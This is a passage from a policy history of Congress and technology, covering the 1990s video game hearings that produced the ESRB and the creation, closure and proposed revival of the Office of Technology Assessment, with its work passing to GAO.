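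Sega was already rating its own games, but its rival Nintendo refused to use Sega's ratings. Hours before the hearing, the industry announced that it would develop a common system. The senators held another hearing in March 1994, and that July the companies formed a trade association, which later set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. Supermarket News' *Rating system gets 2 senators votes* reports that 12 manufacturers, including Sega and Nintendo, formed the association because of the hearings and the proposed legislation. The two senators praised its plan and were less enthusiastic about a competing plan from computer software publishers.

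The hearings deserve more credit for this result than for most others in the table, because Sega and Nintendo had failed to agree until they faced a possible law. The demand was also easy to meet, and a few companies controlled which games reached the shops. The threat of a law worked even though a statute might not have survived in court, because a private rating board let both the companies and the senators avoid a constitutional test.

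GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group* reports that twenty years later the board said 85 percent of American parents knew its ratings, and Lieberman said it proved that self-regulation "can be highly effective". That figure does not measure whether violent games were kept away from children, which is harder to achieve than awareness.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

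From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment. The idea grew out of a complaint about testimony. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska objected that committees took their advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Members also felt outmatched by the president's agencies. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle 1995) concludes that the most important reason for creating the office was that Congress wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch.

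A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. A committee chair, the board or the director could start a study. The staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed with one another, hired contractors for parts of the work, and wrote a report that set out several policy options and their likely consequences. The staff was not allowed to recommend an option. The office produced about 750 reports and shorter papers on subjects such as genetic engineering, climate change and missile defense. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), a *New York Times* article, reported that a major study took 18 months to two years.

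The Office of Technology Assessment was slow to win trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, its board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a columnist had accused Kennedy of taking the office over, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). The board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing the expert panels. A House subcommittee led by Ray Thornton, who had also run the 1977 hearings on recombinant DNA, reviewed the office and recommended continued support.

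In 1984 the Pentagon asked the Office of Technology Assessment to withdraw a paper on President Reagan's missile defense plan, and the office refused. That year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's independence but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan, an accusation many Republicans remembered.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own budget, and the office, with fewer than 200 employees and $22 million a year, was an easy target. Its opponents gave several reasons:

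- **Lateness.** Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said reports appeared after Congress had written the legislation they were meant to inform. The office's director, Roger Herdman, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said his staff gave interim reports and testimony when asked.
- **Duplication.** Ron Packard, who managed the bill that cut the office's funding, said that other congressional agencies could do the same work. This was the weakest argument, since Congress later spent years building up the same ability elsewhere.
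- **Bias.** Democrats had controlled at least one chamber throughout the office's life, so Republicans had reason to suspect that its questions were Democratic ones, even when they had no complaint about the answers.

Supporters add that the office had too few allies. Only senior members could request a study, so most newly elected members hardly knew it existed. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," its former director John Gibbons told Leary. This is the best explanation for why Congress closed an office that had defenders in both parties. The decision was fairly close. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, and a Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from a newsletter for social scientists. Senate appropriators thought the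 merger would damage the research service. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close the office, which shut at the end of September.

Most of the work eventually passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that its science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. Since 2019 the team had published 32 full assessments, including two on generative AI, and 53 two-page briefings that take about three months each. It also advises members directly, sometimes within a day, which addresses the old complaint about lateness. This is GAO's own account of its success, and its budget has since tightened. Its 2027 request would support about 450 fewer positions agency-wide than it had in late 2024, according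 to FedScoop.

The table gives little support to the idea that Congress has trouble with new technology because it lost the Office of Technology Assessment. Six of the 23 episodes began while the office was open, and only one of them, on wiretaps, produced a regulatory statute before the office closed. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* noted in 1995 that the office's reports had a clear, identifiable impact only occasionally. Better advice could not have settled the disputes over state law, embryos or floor time that stopped most of the failed bills. It might have helped with disputes over fact, such as whether the FBI needed Apple to open a phone.

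Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to create a successor called the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano of California, the lead sponsor, said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future", according to Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

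The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Staff borrowed from industry would bring current knowledge, but also some of the conflicts of interest that Bartlett complained about. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in the session.
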